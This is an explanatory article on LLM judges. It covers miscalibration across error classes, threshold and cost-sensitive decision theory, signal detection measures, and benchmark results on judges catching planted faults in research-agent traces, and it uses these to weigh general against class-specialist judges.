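# General and class-specialist LLM judges: miscalibration across error classes and the case for routing

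## What an LLM judge does and what it means for one to be miscalibrated

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or labels the output of another system, usually another language model. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, grade summaries, screen replies for unsafe content and check the references in papers. Often a judge has to tell apart several kinds of fault, or choose among several verdicts, and each of these is an error class. A general judge covers all the classes with one model and one prompt, while a class-specialist judge has a prompt, model or training made for one class. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, argued that a general judge "can easily become miscalibrated" when its classes need different amounts of evidence, and they proposed using class-specialist judges instead.

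### What goes in and what comes out

A judge receives a question or task, one or more answers to it, and usually a rubric (written instructions on what counts as good). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the method, describes judges that pick the better of two answers or declare a tie, judges that score a single answer, and judges that grade using a reference solution.

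In one of their examples, a user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. One chatbot repeats three times that the money supply increases. The other explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as the judge, reads both conversations and writes a short verdict that the first answer is repetitive and lacks clear examples, while the second is relevant and accurate and therefore better.

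That output is a preference, but other judges return a number or a label. A scoring prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for step-by-step reasoning followed by an integer from 1 to 10. *Azure OpenAI graders*, Microsoft's documentation for a commercial set of evaluation tools, lists one grader that returns a number between 0 and 1 and another that sorts text into categories the developer chooses, some of which count as a pass.

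LLM judging spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found LLM judges in under 1% of those from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human ratings. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) looked at papers that introduce or update benchmarks and found LLM scoring in 25.8% of those from January to August 2024 and in 40.3% of those from the same months of 2026.

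When researchers do check a judge, they tend to report how often it agrees with trusted labels, which makes the judge look better than it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that correcting for chance agreement lowered the rate by 33 to 41 percentage points on one benchmark. A single agreement rate also doesn't show which kinds of cases the judge gets wrong.

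### Counting errors by class

A confusion matrix counts cases by their true class and the class the judge assigned. Li and colleagues published one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which they prompted to classify 2,450 citations as real, fabricated or uncertain. They made the citations from genuine references, leaving some intact and altering others. Real citations match a publication, apart from harmless formatting differences. Fabricated ones contain an error that outside sources can expose. Uncertain ones cannot safely be judged either way, for example because an author appears under a nickname or no public source records the page numbers.

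| True class | Judged real | Judged uncertain | Judged fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 958 | 5 | 60 | 1,023 |
| Uncertain | 19 | 78 | 174 | 271 |
| Fabricated | 36 | 2 | 1,118 | 1,156 |

Here, fabrication is the fault to catch, and every other citation counts as sound. The judge produces 60 + 174 = 234 false positives, which are sound citations it flags as fabricated, and 36 + 2 = 38 false negatives, which are fabricated citations it misses. The other common measures are calculated from these counts.

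- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of faulty cases that the judge flags: 1,118 of 1,156, or 96.7%.
- Specificity is the share of sound cases that it passes: 1,060 of 1,294, or 81.9%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 1,118 of 1,352, or 82.7%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Here it is 89.2%, and it falls sharply when either ingredient is low.

The same calculations for the uncertain class give a precision of 91.8%, a recall of 28.8% and an F1 of 43.8%. GPT-5.5 rarely returned "uncertain", but was mostly right when it did. Nearly all its misses were citations with a detail that no public source records. It recognised only 3.9% of these as uncertain and labelled most of them as fabricated, whereas it recognised 78.0% of the citations with a nickname or a variant spelling. The overall accuracy of 88% does not show this weakness.

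Precision and F1 depend on how common the fault is, but sensitivity and specificity need not. Nearly half of the benchmark's citations are fabricated. If a batch of 10,000 instead contained only 100 fabricated citations, and the judge erred at the rates in the table, it would flag 97 of them and about 581 of the 9,900 real ones, so only one flag in seven would be right.

Judges' errors also distort the averages that people compute from their verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and catches 70% of wrong ones. By their formula, a system that is right half the time would appear to be right 60% of the time, because the judge lets through more wrong answers than it rejects correct ones. (They treat a correct answer as the positive case, so "sensitivity" and "specificity" trade places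 in their paper.)

### Two meanings of "miscalibrated"

In statistics, a judge is calibrated when its stated confidence matches observed frequency, so 70% of the cases it gives a 70% probability turn out true. The standard measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If the verdicts at 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, that bin has a gap of 10 points. The average can be low even when the gap is large for one kind of case, so a stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of many groups as well as overall.

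Results on this measure vary widely. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, gave most verdicts a confidence of 90 to 100%, but their accuracy was well below that. GPT-4o's calibration error was between 39 and 47 points. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) found errors of at most 6 points for seven of eight judges and 10 points for the eighth, Qwen3.5-27B. But its method first uses human votes to fit the conversion from score to probability. The small errors are evidence that a judge's scores can yield good probabilities after this adjustment, but they don't show whether the confidence a judge states without it is well calibrated.

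The other meaning of "miscalibrated" concerns the threshold, the score or amount of evidence above which a judge gives a certain verdict. Setting the threshold for "fabricated" too low produces more false positives, and setting it too high produces more false negatives. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes this using signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates where the threshold is set from the ability to tell good work from bad. A change in either can change a judge's accuracy.

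A judge can be well calibrated in the statistical sense and still have a badly placed threshold. Suppose it gives each of ten citations a 60% chance of being fabricated, and six of them are. Its probabilities are exactly right, but with a threshold of 50% it labels all ten "fabricated", and four authors face a false accusation. Conversely, a judge that is 99% confident in verdicts that are right 90% of the time is overconfident, though its threshold may be in the best possible place.

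The remedies differ too. Cacioli (2026) argues in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that poor discrimination calls for a better model, while a misplaced threshold only needs to be moved. (Signal detection theory uses "sensitivity" for discrimination, not for the share of faulty cases flagged.) Cacioli illustrates the difference with two small models answering factual questions. Llama-3-8B had the lower calibration error, while Mistral-7B had the higher discrimination score, 1.97 against 1.39. These numbers are fragile, though the distinction between discrimination and threshold placement does not depend on them. Binning the data differently lowers Mistral's score to around 1.5, and Llama is ahead on the area under the curve, a measure that assumes less about the data.

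An engineer can change the threshold of a conventional classifier, but a prompted LLM judge that returns only a label exposes no threshold to adjust. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead ask the judge for a graded verdict and set the threshold themselves. Moving the threshold traces a curve for each judge, which plots the share of harmless rewordings that leave its verdict unchanged against the share of real changes in meaning that alter it. Each judge's default setting is an arbitrary point on its curve, and Chen and colleagues prove that when two judges are compared at their defaults, the one that looks more responsive can be the worse judge.

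The rubric's wording also moves the threshold. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a more lenient rubric flipped 32.0% to 70.5% of verdicts across four models, and at least 99% of the flips went from "unsafe" to "safe".

Research on essay scoring calls a judge's general strictness "severity". *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the severity of twelve judges spanned 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. If the pass mark is fixed, a severe judge has the same effect as a high threshold. Some authors use "calibration" to mean correcting a judge's scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), for example, uses it for methods that map a judge's scores onto human ones.

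Li and colleagues use "miscalibrated" to refer to a judge's evidence threshold. They argue that one judge becomes miscalibrated because it must apply different thresholds to real, uncertain and fabricated citations. They assess the verdicts by accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and do not test stated probabilities. Under their definitions, a made-up page number counts as fabricated only if some source records a conflicting one; otherwise, the citation is uncertain. The same false detail can therefore belong to either class, depending on what the public record contains.

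### Classes known in advance and classes that are the answer

A developer knows some error classes before the judge runs. If the task is to check a summary first for fluency and then for consistency with its source, each request includes the criterion. The dataset or product that a case came from is also on record. The developer can use this information to divide cases in advance into subsets, called slices, and send each slice to its own specialist without guessing. The classes "real", "uncertain" and "fabricated" can't be used this way because they are what the judge has to determine.

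Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, require that any signal used to select a judge for a case be computable before that judge is called. They allow human labels for grouping cases in an audit set, a sample with trusted labels for measuring judges, but not for selecting a judge for a new case. The signal can be metadata, the output of a classifier or automatic check, or disagreement among judges that have already run. In their test on jailbreaks (attempts to make a chatbot produce forbidden content), they therefore assigned cases by the output of an existing classifier rather than by the human safety label.

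Statisticians meet the same obstacle in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels with a guaranteed chance of including the true one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to make the guarantee hold within each class. Past cases are already labeled by class, but a new case is not, so the procedure tries each label in turn, compares the case with past cases of that class, and keeps the labels that fit. For a citation, it might keep both "uncertain" and "fabricated". A system that sends each citation to only one specialist cannot keep both options open, because the choice of specialist is already a first guess at the verdict.

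### Three claims that need separate evidence

The argument for specialists starts with the claim that judges make more errors on some classes than on others. Error counts on an audit set can establish this, and the matrix above does so for one model, GPT-5.5, on one synthetic benchmark. The model wrongly labelled 5.9% of the real citations and 64.2% of the uncertain ones as fabricated.

A confusion matrix cannot show whether a single threshold causes the inequality. Uncertain citations may be harder to tell from fabricated ones. GPT-5.5 may have defined "uncertain" differently from its examiners, or it may have lacked evidence. Missing evidence can greatly increase a judge's errors. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. Testing the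 threshold explanation requires holding the judge and its evidence fixed, moving the threshold for one class, and checking whether the inequality disappears.

Even if a general judge is shown to apply the wrong threshold to some error classes, giving each class its own cutoff is a simpler remedy than using separate judges, provided the general judge returns graded scores. The case for specialists therefore needs experiments in which they outperform a general judge with per-class cutoffs. Both must use the same underlying model and the same evidence, and the results must include cases sent to the wrong specialist.

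## Why one threshold can fail across several error classes, and when it does not

A threshold sets how sure a judge must be before it flags a case, so its best position depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a case is faulty, c_FP the cost of flagging a sound case, and c_FN the cost of passing a faulty one. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Flagging then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and passing has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p exceeds

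t* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Elkan (2001) derived this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* from the general rule of choosing the verdict with the lowest expected cost. If both mistakes are equally bad, t* is 0.5. If falsely accusing an author of inventing a reference is four times as bad as missing an invented one, t* is 0.8.

The formula needs the true probability, but a judge supplies only a score. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if the score is calibrated, t* is still the best cutoff based on the score alone. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that without calibration, the developer must either correct the scores or search for a better cutoff. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier, gives probabilities that are too extreme but usually ranks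 cases correctly. A cutoff tuned on labelled cases works well for it.

### Calibration inside each class

Suppose a judge screens for two error classes, and the developer knows which class each case concerns. If the scores are calibrated within each class, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a fault, whichever class the case concerns. If missed faults are also equally harmful in both classes, and false alarms are too, one threshold is optimal for both. This holds even if faults are rarer or harder to detect in one class, because calibrated scores already reflect that.

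One threshold can fail across classes even when the judge is calibrated over all cases together. Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.7 to 100 cases of class A and 100 cases of class B, and that 90 of the class A cases and 50 of the class B cases are faulty. Let the loss be 3 for a false flag and 2 for a miss, so that the threshold t* is 0.6.

| | Class A | Class B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a score of 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
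| Truly faulty | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Cost of flagging them all | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| Cost of passing them all | 180 | 100 | 280 |

Pooled calibration is perfect, since every case has a score of 0.7 and 140 of the 200 are faulty. The judge flags all of them, at a cost of 180. But in class B a flag has an expected cost of 1.5 and a pass has an expected cost of 1, so passing is better there, even though half of the cases are faulty. Flagging class A and passing class B would cost 130. No single threshold can do this, because the two classes have the same score.

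The developer could raise the cutoff for class B above 0.7, or correct the scores to 0.9 in class A and 0.5 in class B and keep the threshold at 0.6. Both repairs keep the general judge, and neither shows which 50 cases in class B are faulty.

The uncorrected scores fail a standard called multicalibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to prevent algorithms from treating groups of people unfairly. Multicalibration requires that, within each group in a chosen collection, the cases that receive a given score v have an average true probability within a tolerance α of v. (The formal definition exempts a small fraction of cases.) In the example, the score is off by 0.2 in both classes. The groups may overlap, so a case can belong to both "long answers" and "medical questions". *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*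 (2026) describes known biases of LLM judges, such as a preference for longer answers, as miscalibration within groups of this kind.

Like slices, the groups must be identifiable without knowing the true verdict. In a group made up entirely of fabricated citations, every item is an error, so a calibrated judge would have to give each one a score of 1, which only a perfect judge could do.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an example in which a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both. If a broadcaster announces rain whenever the chance exceeds 50%, it announces rain every day in the wetter city and never in the drier one. The false-positive rates are therefore 100% and 0%, yet the threshold is the best one for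 both cities if false alarms and missed rain are equally bad. So when confusion matrices show unequal error rates across classes, that does not prove the threshold is misplaced.

### Unequal costs

The other condition for a single threshold is that mistakes cost the same in every class. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment if it is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

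A bank needs only one fraud model to apply different thresholds to payments of different sizes. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when misclassification costs vary by record, each record needs its own threshold. Similarly, one calibrated judge can check answers for both dangerous medical advice and clumsy wording if the developer sets a separate threshold for each. Missing dangerous advice is far worse than missing clumsy wording, so the judge should flag dangerous advice on weaker evidence.

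### Rare faults

A judge can tell faulty cases from sound ones equally well in two classes, yet its flags will be correct less often in the class where faults are rarer. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95 in both classes. If 20% of cases are faulty, 1,000 cases yield 180 correct flags and 40 false ones, a precision of about 82%. If 1% are faulty, 1,000 cases yield 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones, a precision of about 15%.

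Elkan proves a theorem for converting a probability that is right at one base rate into one that is right at another. It assumes that faulty cases look the same in both populations, and that sound cases do too. The corrected odds of a fault, p/(1 − p), equal the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. A score of 0.7 that is right where 20% of cases are faulty becomes less than 0.09 where 1% are. Applying a threshold of 0.60 to the corrected scores gives the same decisions as applying one of about 0.97 to the uncorrected scores. The threshold for uncorrected scores can also fall, as in an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021). There, a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives is used where positives are four times as common as negatives, and the right threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

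Scores that are calibrated within each class already account for the base rate. But a prompted judge usually receives one case at a time, without information about how common the fault is. Stating the base rate in the prompt does not reliably fix this. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had six open models judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, both before and after the models were trained to be assistants. When the prompt gave a base rate, the models without this training shifted their answers less than the change in prior odds warranted, and most of the trained models shifted theirs more. If the judge returns a usable score, the developer can correct for the base rate arithmetically outside the model.

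### Thresholds that maximise F1

Researchers often evaluate judges by F1 rather than expected cost, and F1 has a different optimal threshold. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, for calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of flags and faulty cases. Flagging one more case, with probability p of being faulty, adds 2p on average to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. In a large batch, that raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so flagging more cases helps until p falls to half of F1.

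A judge that can reach an F1 of 0.90 on one class should therefore use a threshold of 0.45 there. If it can reach only 0.40 on another class, it should use 0.20. By the cost formula, a threshold of 0.20 corresponds to a miss being four times as bad as a false flag, while 0.45 corresponds to a miss being only 1.2 times as bad. These ratios were not chosen by anyone and depend only on how well the judge performs on each class.

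The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold can never be above 0.5, even if false accusations are the main thing to avoid. The threshold also depends on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 10% chance of being positive. It is flagged if every other case in its batch has a lower probability. In a large batch where all the others are at 50%, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the case is not flagged.

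A classifier that has no information about a class maximises F1 by flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues warn of this in the tagging of medical articles with 26,853 subject labels. If the features that predict the rare labels are lost, maximising the average F1 across labels leads the classifier to assign those labels frequently. Other measures have different optimal thresholds. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) proposes one that is highest when the threshold on the probability of a fault is half the precision.

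F1 can therefore distort a comparison between specialists and a general judge. Specialists that each have a suitable threshold can achieve a higher average F1 than a general judge with one threshold, even if they are no better at telling faulty cases from sound ones. This is another reason to give the general judge a separate F1-optimal threshold for each class before comparing it with specialists.

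### Weak discrimination or a shifted threshold

Signal detection theory offers a way to find out which of these two problems a judge has. It assumes that each case gives the judge some amount of evidence for a fault, and that the amounts for faulty and sound cases follow two overlapping bell curves. The hit rate H is another name for sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate FA is 1 minus the specificity. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to a language model's decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

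d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The discrimination measure d' is the distance between the two curves, and the criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The judge flags more readily when c is negative and less readily when it is positive.

| Class | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
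|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.6 | +0.8 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

In this invented example, the judge misses half of the faults in class B and only a tenth of those in class A, but it discriminates almost equally well in both. Lowering the threshold for class B until its criterion matches that of class A would produce a hit rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 33%. In class C, the threshold is already exactly in the middle, but the judge can barely tell faulty cases from sound ones, so only better discrimination would help. Lowering the threshold until the judge catches 90% of the faults would also make it flag 78% of the sound cases.

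The same calculation on the counts Li and colleagues published for GPT-5.5 gives a d' of about 3.4 between fabricated and real citations, but only 1.5 between fabricated and uncertain ones. Raising the threshold for "fabricated" until the error rates for those last two classes are equal would reduce the share of uncertain citations wrongly labeled fabricated from 64% to about 23%, but raise the share of fabricated citations missed from 3% to 23%. A different threshold would change which mistakes GPT-5.5 makes, but much of the problem is that it separates the two classes poorly.

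These figures are rough because the formulas assume both bell curves have the same width. Cacioli tested this assumption on three small models answering factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. When the widths differ, a d' calculated from a single pair of rates changes somewhat as the threshold moves. Measuring the rates at several thresholds avoids this problem but requires a graded score.

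A developer also cannot adjust the threshold by changing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Cacioli found that temperature changed both the criterion and discrimination, rather than only the criterion as expected. It also changed the answers, and one model's accuracy fell from 59% at the lowest temperature to 34% at the highest.

*Beyond Accuracy* found that a shift in threshold made LLM judges less accurate in one experiment. Five judges assessed restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, each with several requirements. Some recommendations violated one requirement, and the judges were always shown a customer review that revealed the violation. The experiment varied the recommender's account of how it had checked its choice, and whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described. When the reviews had no labels, the judges rejected 60%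 of correct recommendations that came with a detailed account and 39% of those that came with none. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, while d' rose slightly from 2.4 to 2.7 and the criterion moved from −0.9 to −1.6. The judges caught 99 to 100% of the violations throughout. d' is hard to estimate at such extreme rates, but the judges had clearly not become worse at spotting violations.

Per 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the detailed account led the judges to catch 7 more violations but also to reject 105 more correct recommendations. This is an improvement only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a t* of about 0.06.

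To correct a shifted threshold, a developer needs a score that differs between right and wrong verdicts. For Qwen3-Next-80B, one of the five judges, average reported confidence was 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so no cutoff on that confidence would remove many of the false alarms. Gemma-3-27B's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it wrongly rejected a recommendation, a difference a developer could use to set a cutoff.

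Laubrock found that models' answers often ranked AI-written and human texts in the wrong order, so that discrimination was below chance, even though simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could tell the texts apart well. A badly placed threshold can't explain this, because moving a threshold changes how many texts a model calls AI-written but not their order. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's training data improved its answers on newspaper and textbook passages but inverted them on chat messages. A judge trained for one class may therefore do harm on cases from another.

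### What "uncertain" can mean

When a judge may answer "uncertain", the penalty for withholding a verdict determines when it should do so. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow published the classic rule, which is to withhold a verdict whenever the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and c for withholding one, the judge should withhold a verdict whenever p, the probability of an error, lies between c and 1 − c. When c is 0.2, the judge flags cases with p above 0.8, passes those with p below 0.2 and answers "uncertain" for the rest.

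When false flags and misses have unequal penalties, the band is no longer symmetrical. Suppose the penalty is again 3 for a false flag and 2 for a miss, and is 1 for an "uncertain". Flagging has an expected penalty below 1 if p is above 0.67, and passing does if p is below 0.5, so "uncertain" is the best answer between those values. The band narrows as the penalty for "uncertain" rises, and vanishes when that penalty reaches 1.2. A judge that treats "uncertain" as a failure and penalizes it heavily will therefore rarely use it, even if its probabilities are good.

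Chow's rule, like t*, depends on correct probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that when the probabilities contain errors, a single threshold can withhold verdicts on the wrong cases. They give each class its own threshold and prove that, for any share of withheld verdicts, some set of class thresholds does at least as well as Chow's single one. This guarantee means little in practice, because setting all the class thresholds to the same value reproduces Chow's rule, and better values are hard to find from limited data. In their experiment, two classifiers sorted farmland by crop or ground cover in optical and radar images, and class thresholds gave higher accuracy at every rejection rate up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to measure accuracy, which favours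 the method with more thresholds to adjust.

According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), using a single threshold assumes that confidence is equally reliable everywhere. Separate thresholds help when a model is more accurate on some classes than on others, or when mistakes on some classes are more serious, but setting them takes more data. The alternative is to recalibrate the confidence so that one threshold is enough. These conclusions also apply to LLM judges.

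Chow's "uncertain" means that the judge's confidence is too low for a decision, whereas in the citation benchmark it is a class for citations whose status the public record cannot settle. A judge can assign 95% probability to that class. It therefore has to estimate three probabilities, and low scores for both "fabricated" and "real" do not amount to an abstention.

A single score also doesn't show why a citation is in doubt. Suppose no source records the page numbers of one citation. For a second citation, one database confirms the page numbers and another contradicts them. Both citations might have a 50% chance of being fabricated, and a rule based only on that number must treat them the same way. But the first needs a wider search, while the second needs someone to decide which database is right.

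Separating missing evidence from conflicting evidence requires at least two numbers. In a different field, *Image Classification with Consistent Supporting Evidence* (2021) measures how much of the evidence is incompatible with a label separately from how often direct evidence for the label is absent. Hendrickx and colleagues draw a related distinction between ambiguous cases, where the classes overlap, and novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. A judge could likewise report "no source found" and "sources disagree" as separate findings. A general judge can provide this richer output as well as a specialist can.

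In the restaurant experiment in *Beyond Accuracy*, judges treated missing evidence as contrary evidence. When the reviews did not state which restaurant they described, about 60% of the false alarms came with the explanation that the judge could not connect the evidence to the recommendation. Labelling the reviews eliminated this explanation and, when the judge was shown the most elaborate account, cut Gemma-3-27B's false alarms from 58% to 30%. In about half of the remaining false alarms across the five judges, the judge rejected a correct recommendation because no review confirmed one of the criteria.

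### When one judge is already optimal

Li and colleagues argue that a general judge struggles because its verdicts require different amounts of evidence. In decision theory, one judge can apply these different standards if it has correct probabilities and a table that scores how bad each error is. The table below gives invented scores for the three citation verdicts.

| True class | Verdict "real" | Verdict "uncertain" | Verdict "fabricated" |
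|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Uncertain | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Fabricated | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a citation has a 15% chance of being real, a 35% chance of being uncertain and a 50% chance of being fabricated. The expected loss is 0.15 × 10 + 0.35 × 5 = 3.25 for the verdict "fabricated", 2.70 for "real" and 0.65 for "uncertain". The judge should therefore answer "uncertain", although "fabricated" is the most probable class. With these losses, it should answer "fabricated" only when the probability of fabrication exceeds a threshold between 83% and 90%. The threshold for "real" is between 67% and 75%. The exact value in each case depends on how the remaining probability is split between the other two classes. The verdicts therefore have different evidence thresholds, even though the judge uses one set of probabilities for all of them.

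No team of specialists with the same information can do better. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) sets out the general result that choosing the verdict with the lowest expected cost for each case also gives the lowest expected cost overall. This holds for any cost table, and the verdicts can include options, such as "abstain", that are not among the true classes. A router with three specialists also assigns a verdict to each case, so at best it can match that cost.

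The result assumes the true probabilities for each case, which is a stronger condition than multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that true probabilities are multicalibrated for every possible collection of groups, but a multicalibrated predictor need not give the true probabilities. For example, a predictor that gives every case in a group the group's average is calibrated for that group but can't tell its members apart. Still, *Omnipredictors* (2021) proves that if a predictor is multicalibrated with respect to a set of competing models, simple adjustments to its output make it nearly as good as the best of them. This holds for a wide range of loss functions, even if the one that applies was unknown during training. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show that post-processing can make any predictor multicalibrated without increasing its squared error against the true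 probabilities.

Specialists can therefore help only where a real judge falls short of this ideal. It may return labels without usable scores, leaving the developer no probabilities to combine with the error costs. Its scores may also be miscalibrated within some classes, and *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds then fail to guarantee error rates. The developer can address both problems with a single judge by asking for graded scores and correcting them class by class. The case for specialists is stronger where the general judge discriminates poorly in some class and a specialist would do better with a different prompt, different training or an additional search. Even then, the improvement has to outweigh the harm from sending cases to the wrong specialist.

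## How much judges' error rates differ by type of failure

Tests with planted errors give the most direct evidence on whether judges miss some kinds of error more than others, because the experimenters know what is wrong with each case. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He et al., 2026) presents such a test for judges of research agents, AI systems that search the web over many steps and write a report with citations.

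### One planted fault at a time

The test cases come from agents' real work. A trace records an agent's reasoning, its calls to tools such as a search engine, and the results. For each case, a language model introduced a single fault by rewriting only one step of a trace or one passage of a report. Two annotators then checked that the altered version contained the fault, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major fault. This produced 472 pairs of original and altered versions: 140 with a reasoning fault, 132 with a tool-use fault and 200 with a fault in the report.

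The faults vary greatly in size. In one trace, the agent searches again for a physics experiment it has already covered instead of moving on to another. One report on selenium in crops has "selenite" where the original has "selenate", a different compound. Another report has "admit" where the grammar requires "admits".

Fourteen judges scored the original and the altered version separately. A judge succeeded on a pair only if it gave the original a higher score. No judge did well. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest overall success rate on reasoning faults (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-codex had the highest on tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%). All the models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The table gives the success rates of three judges by type of fault.

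| Fault | Pairs | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: shallow reflection | 40 | 40.0% | 15.0% | 57.5% |
| Reasoning: repetitive searching | 29 | 41.4% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Reasoning: omitted or invented evidence | 71 | 33.8% | 21.1% | 38.0% |
| Tool use: wrong tool | 11 | 90.9% | 81.8% | 36.4% |
| Tool use: wrong request or irrelevant result | 67 | 55.2% | 49.3% | 28.4% |
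| Tool use: claim without support in the source | 54 | 37.0% | 51.9% | 24.1% |
| Report: incomplete or off topic | 58 | 39.7% | 29.3% | 43.1% |
| Report: bad citation, missing or invented evidence | 83 | 33.7% | 37.3% | 43.4% |
| Report: poor language | 30 | 36.7% | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Report: incoherence | 29 | 48.3% | 48.3% | 65.5% |

GPT-5.4 has one of the widest gaps, with 90.9% accuracy on wrong tools (10 of 11 pairs) and 33.8% on omitted or invented evidence in reasoning (24 of 71 pairs). The 95% confidence intervals are about 62% to 98% and 24% to 45%, so the gap is real, though it could be as small as about 20 points. Eleven pairs are far too few to rank the judges on wrong tools, since missing one more pair puts Claude Opus 4.7 nine points behind GPT-5.4.

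In the larger groups, different judges did poorly on different types of fault. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 64 of the 140 reasoning faults but only 36 of the 132 tool-use faults, while Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 27 reasoning faults and 70 tool-use faults. This matters for the case for specialists, because choosing a different model for each class would gain little if every judge did poorly on the same classes. Using GPT-OSS-120B for reasoning faults and GPT-5.3-codex for the rest would have given 231 successes out of 472, against 204 for GPT-5.3-codex alone.

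That gain is optimistic because the best judges were picked using the same pairs that measured them. Also, a developer knows in advance whether a case is a trace or a report, but not whether the fault in a trace lies in its reasoning or its tool use, so the judges for both kinds of fault would have to read every trace. The benchmark does not measure how many false alarms that would add.

### What ties do to the scores

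Qwen3-32B failed on all 140 reasoning pairs. A judge that guessed would succeed on about half of them if it never gave equal scores. Since a tie counts as a failure, the most likely explanation is that Qwen3-32B gave the two versions the same score nearly every time.

Ties can easily occur. When scoring a whole trace, the judge rates four qualities from 1 to 5 and the experimenters average the ratings, so the smallest possible difference is a quarter of a point. A single altered step in a long trace may not change any of the four ratings. Sometimes an equal score is reasonable, as when two versions of a long report differ only in "admit" and "admits".

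The low success rates in *Time to REFLECT* are evidence that judges often miss faults, but not that they prefer faulty work, because ties count as failures. Suppose a judge scores both versions equally in 60 of 100 pairs, prefers the original in 30 and prefers the altered version in 10. Its success rate is 30%, which looks worse than guessing, but it preferred the original in three-quarters of the pairs where its scores differed. If each tie counted as half a success, its rate would be 60%.

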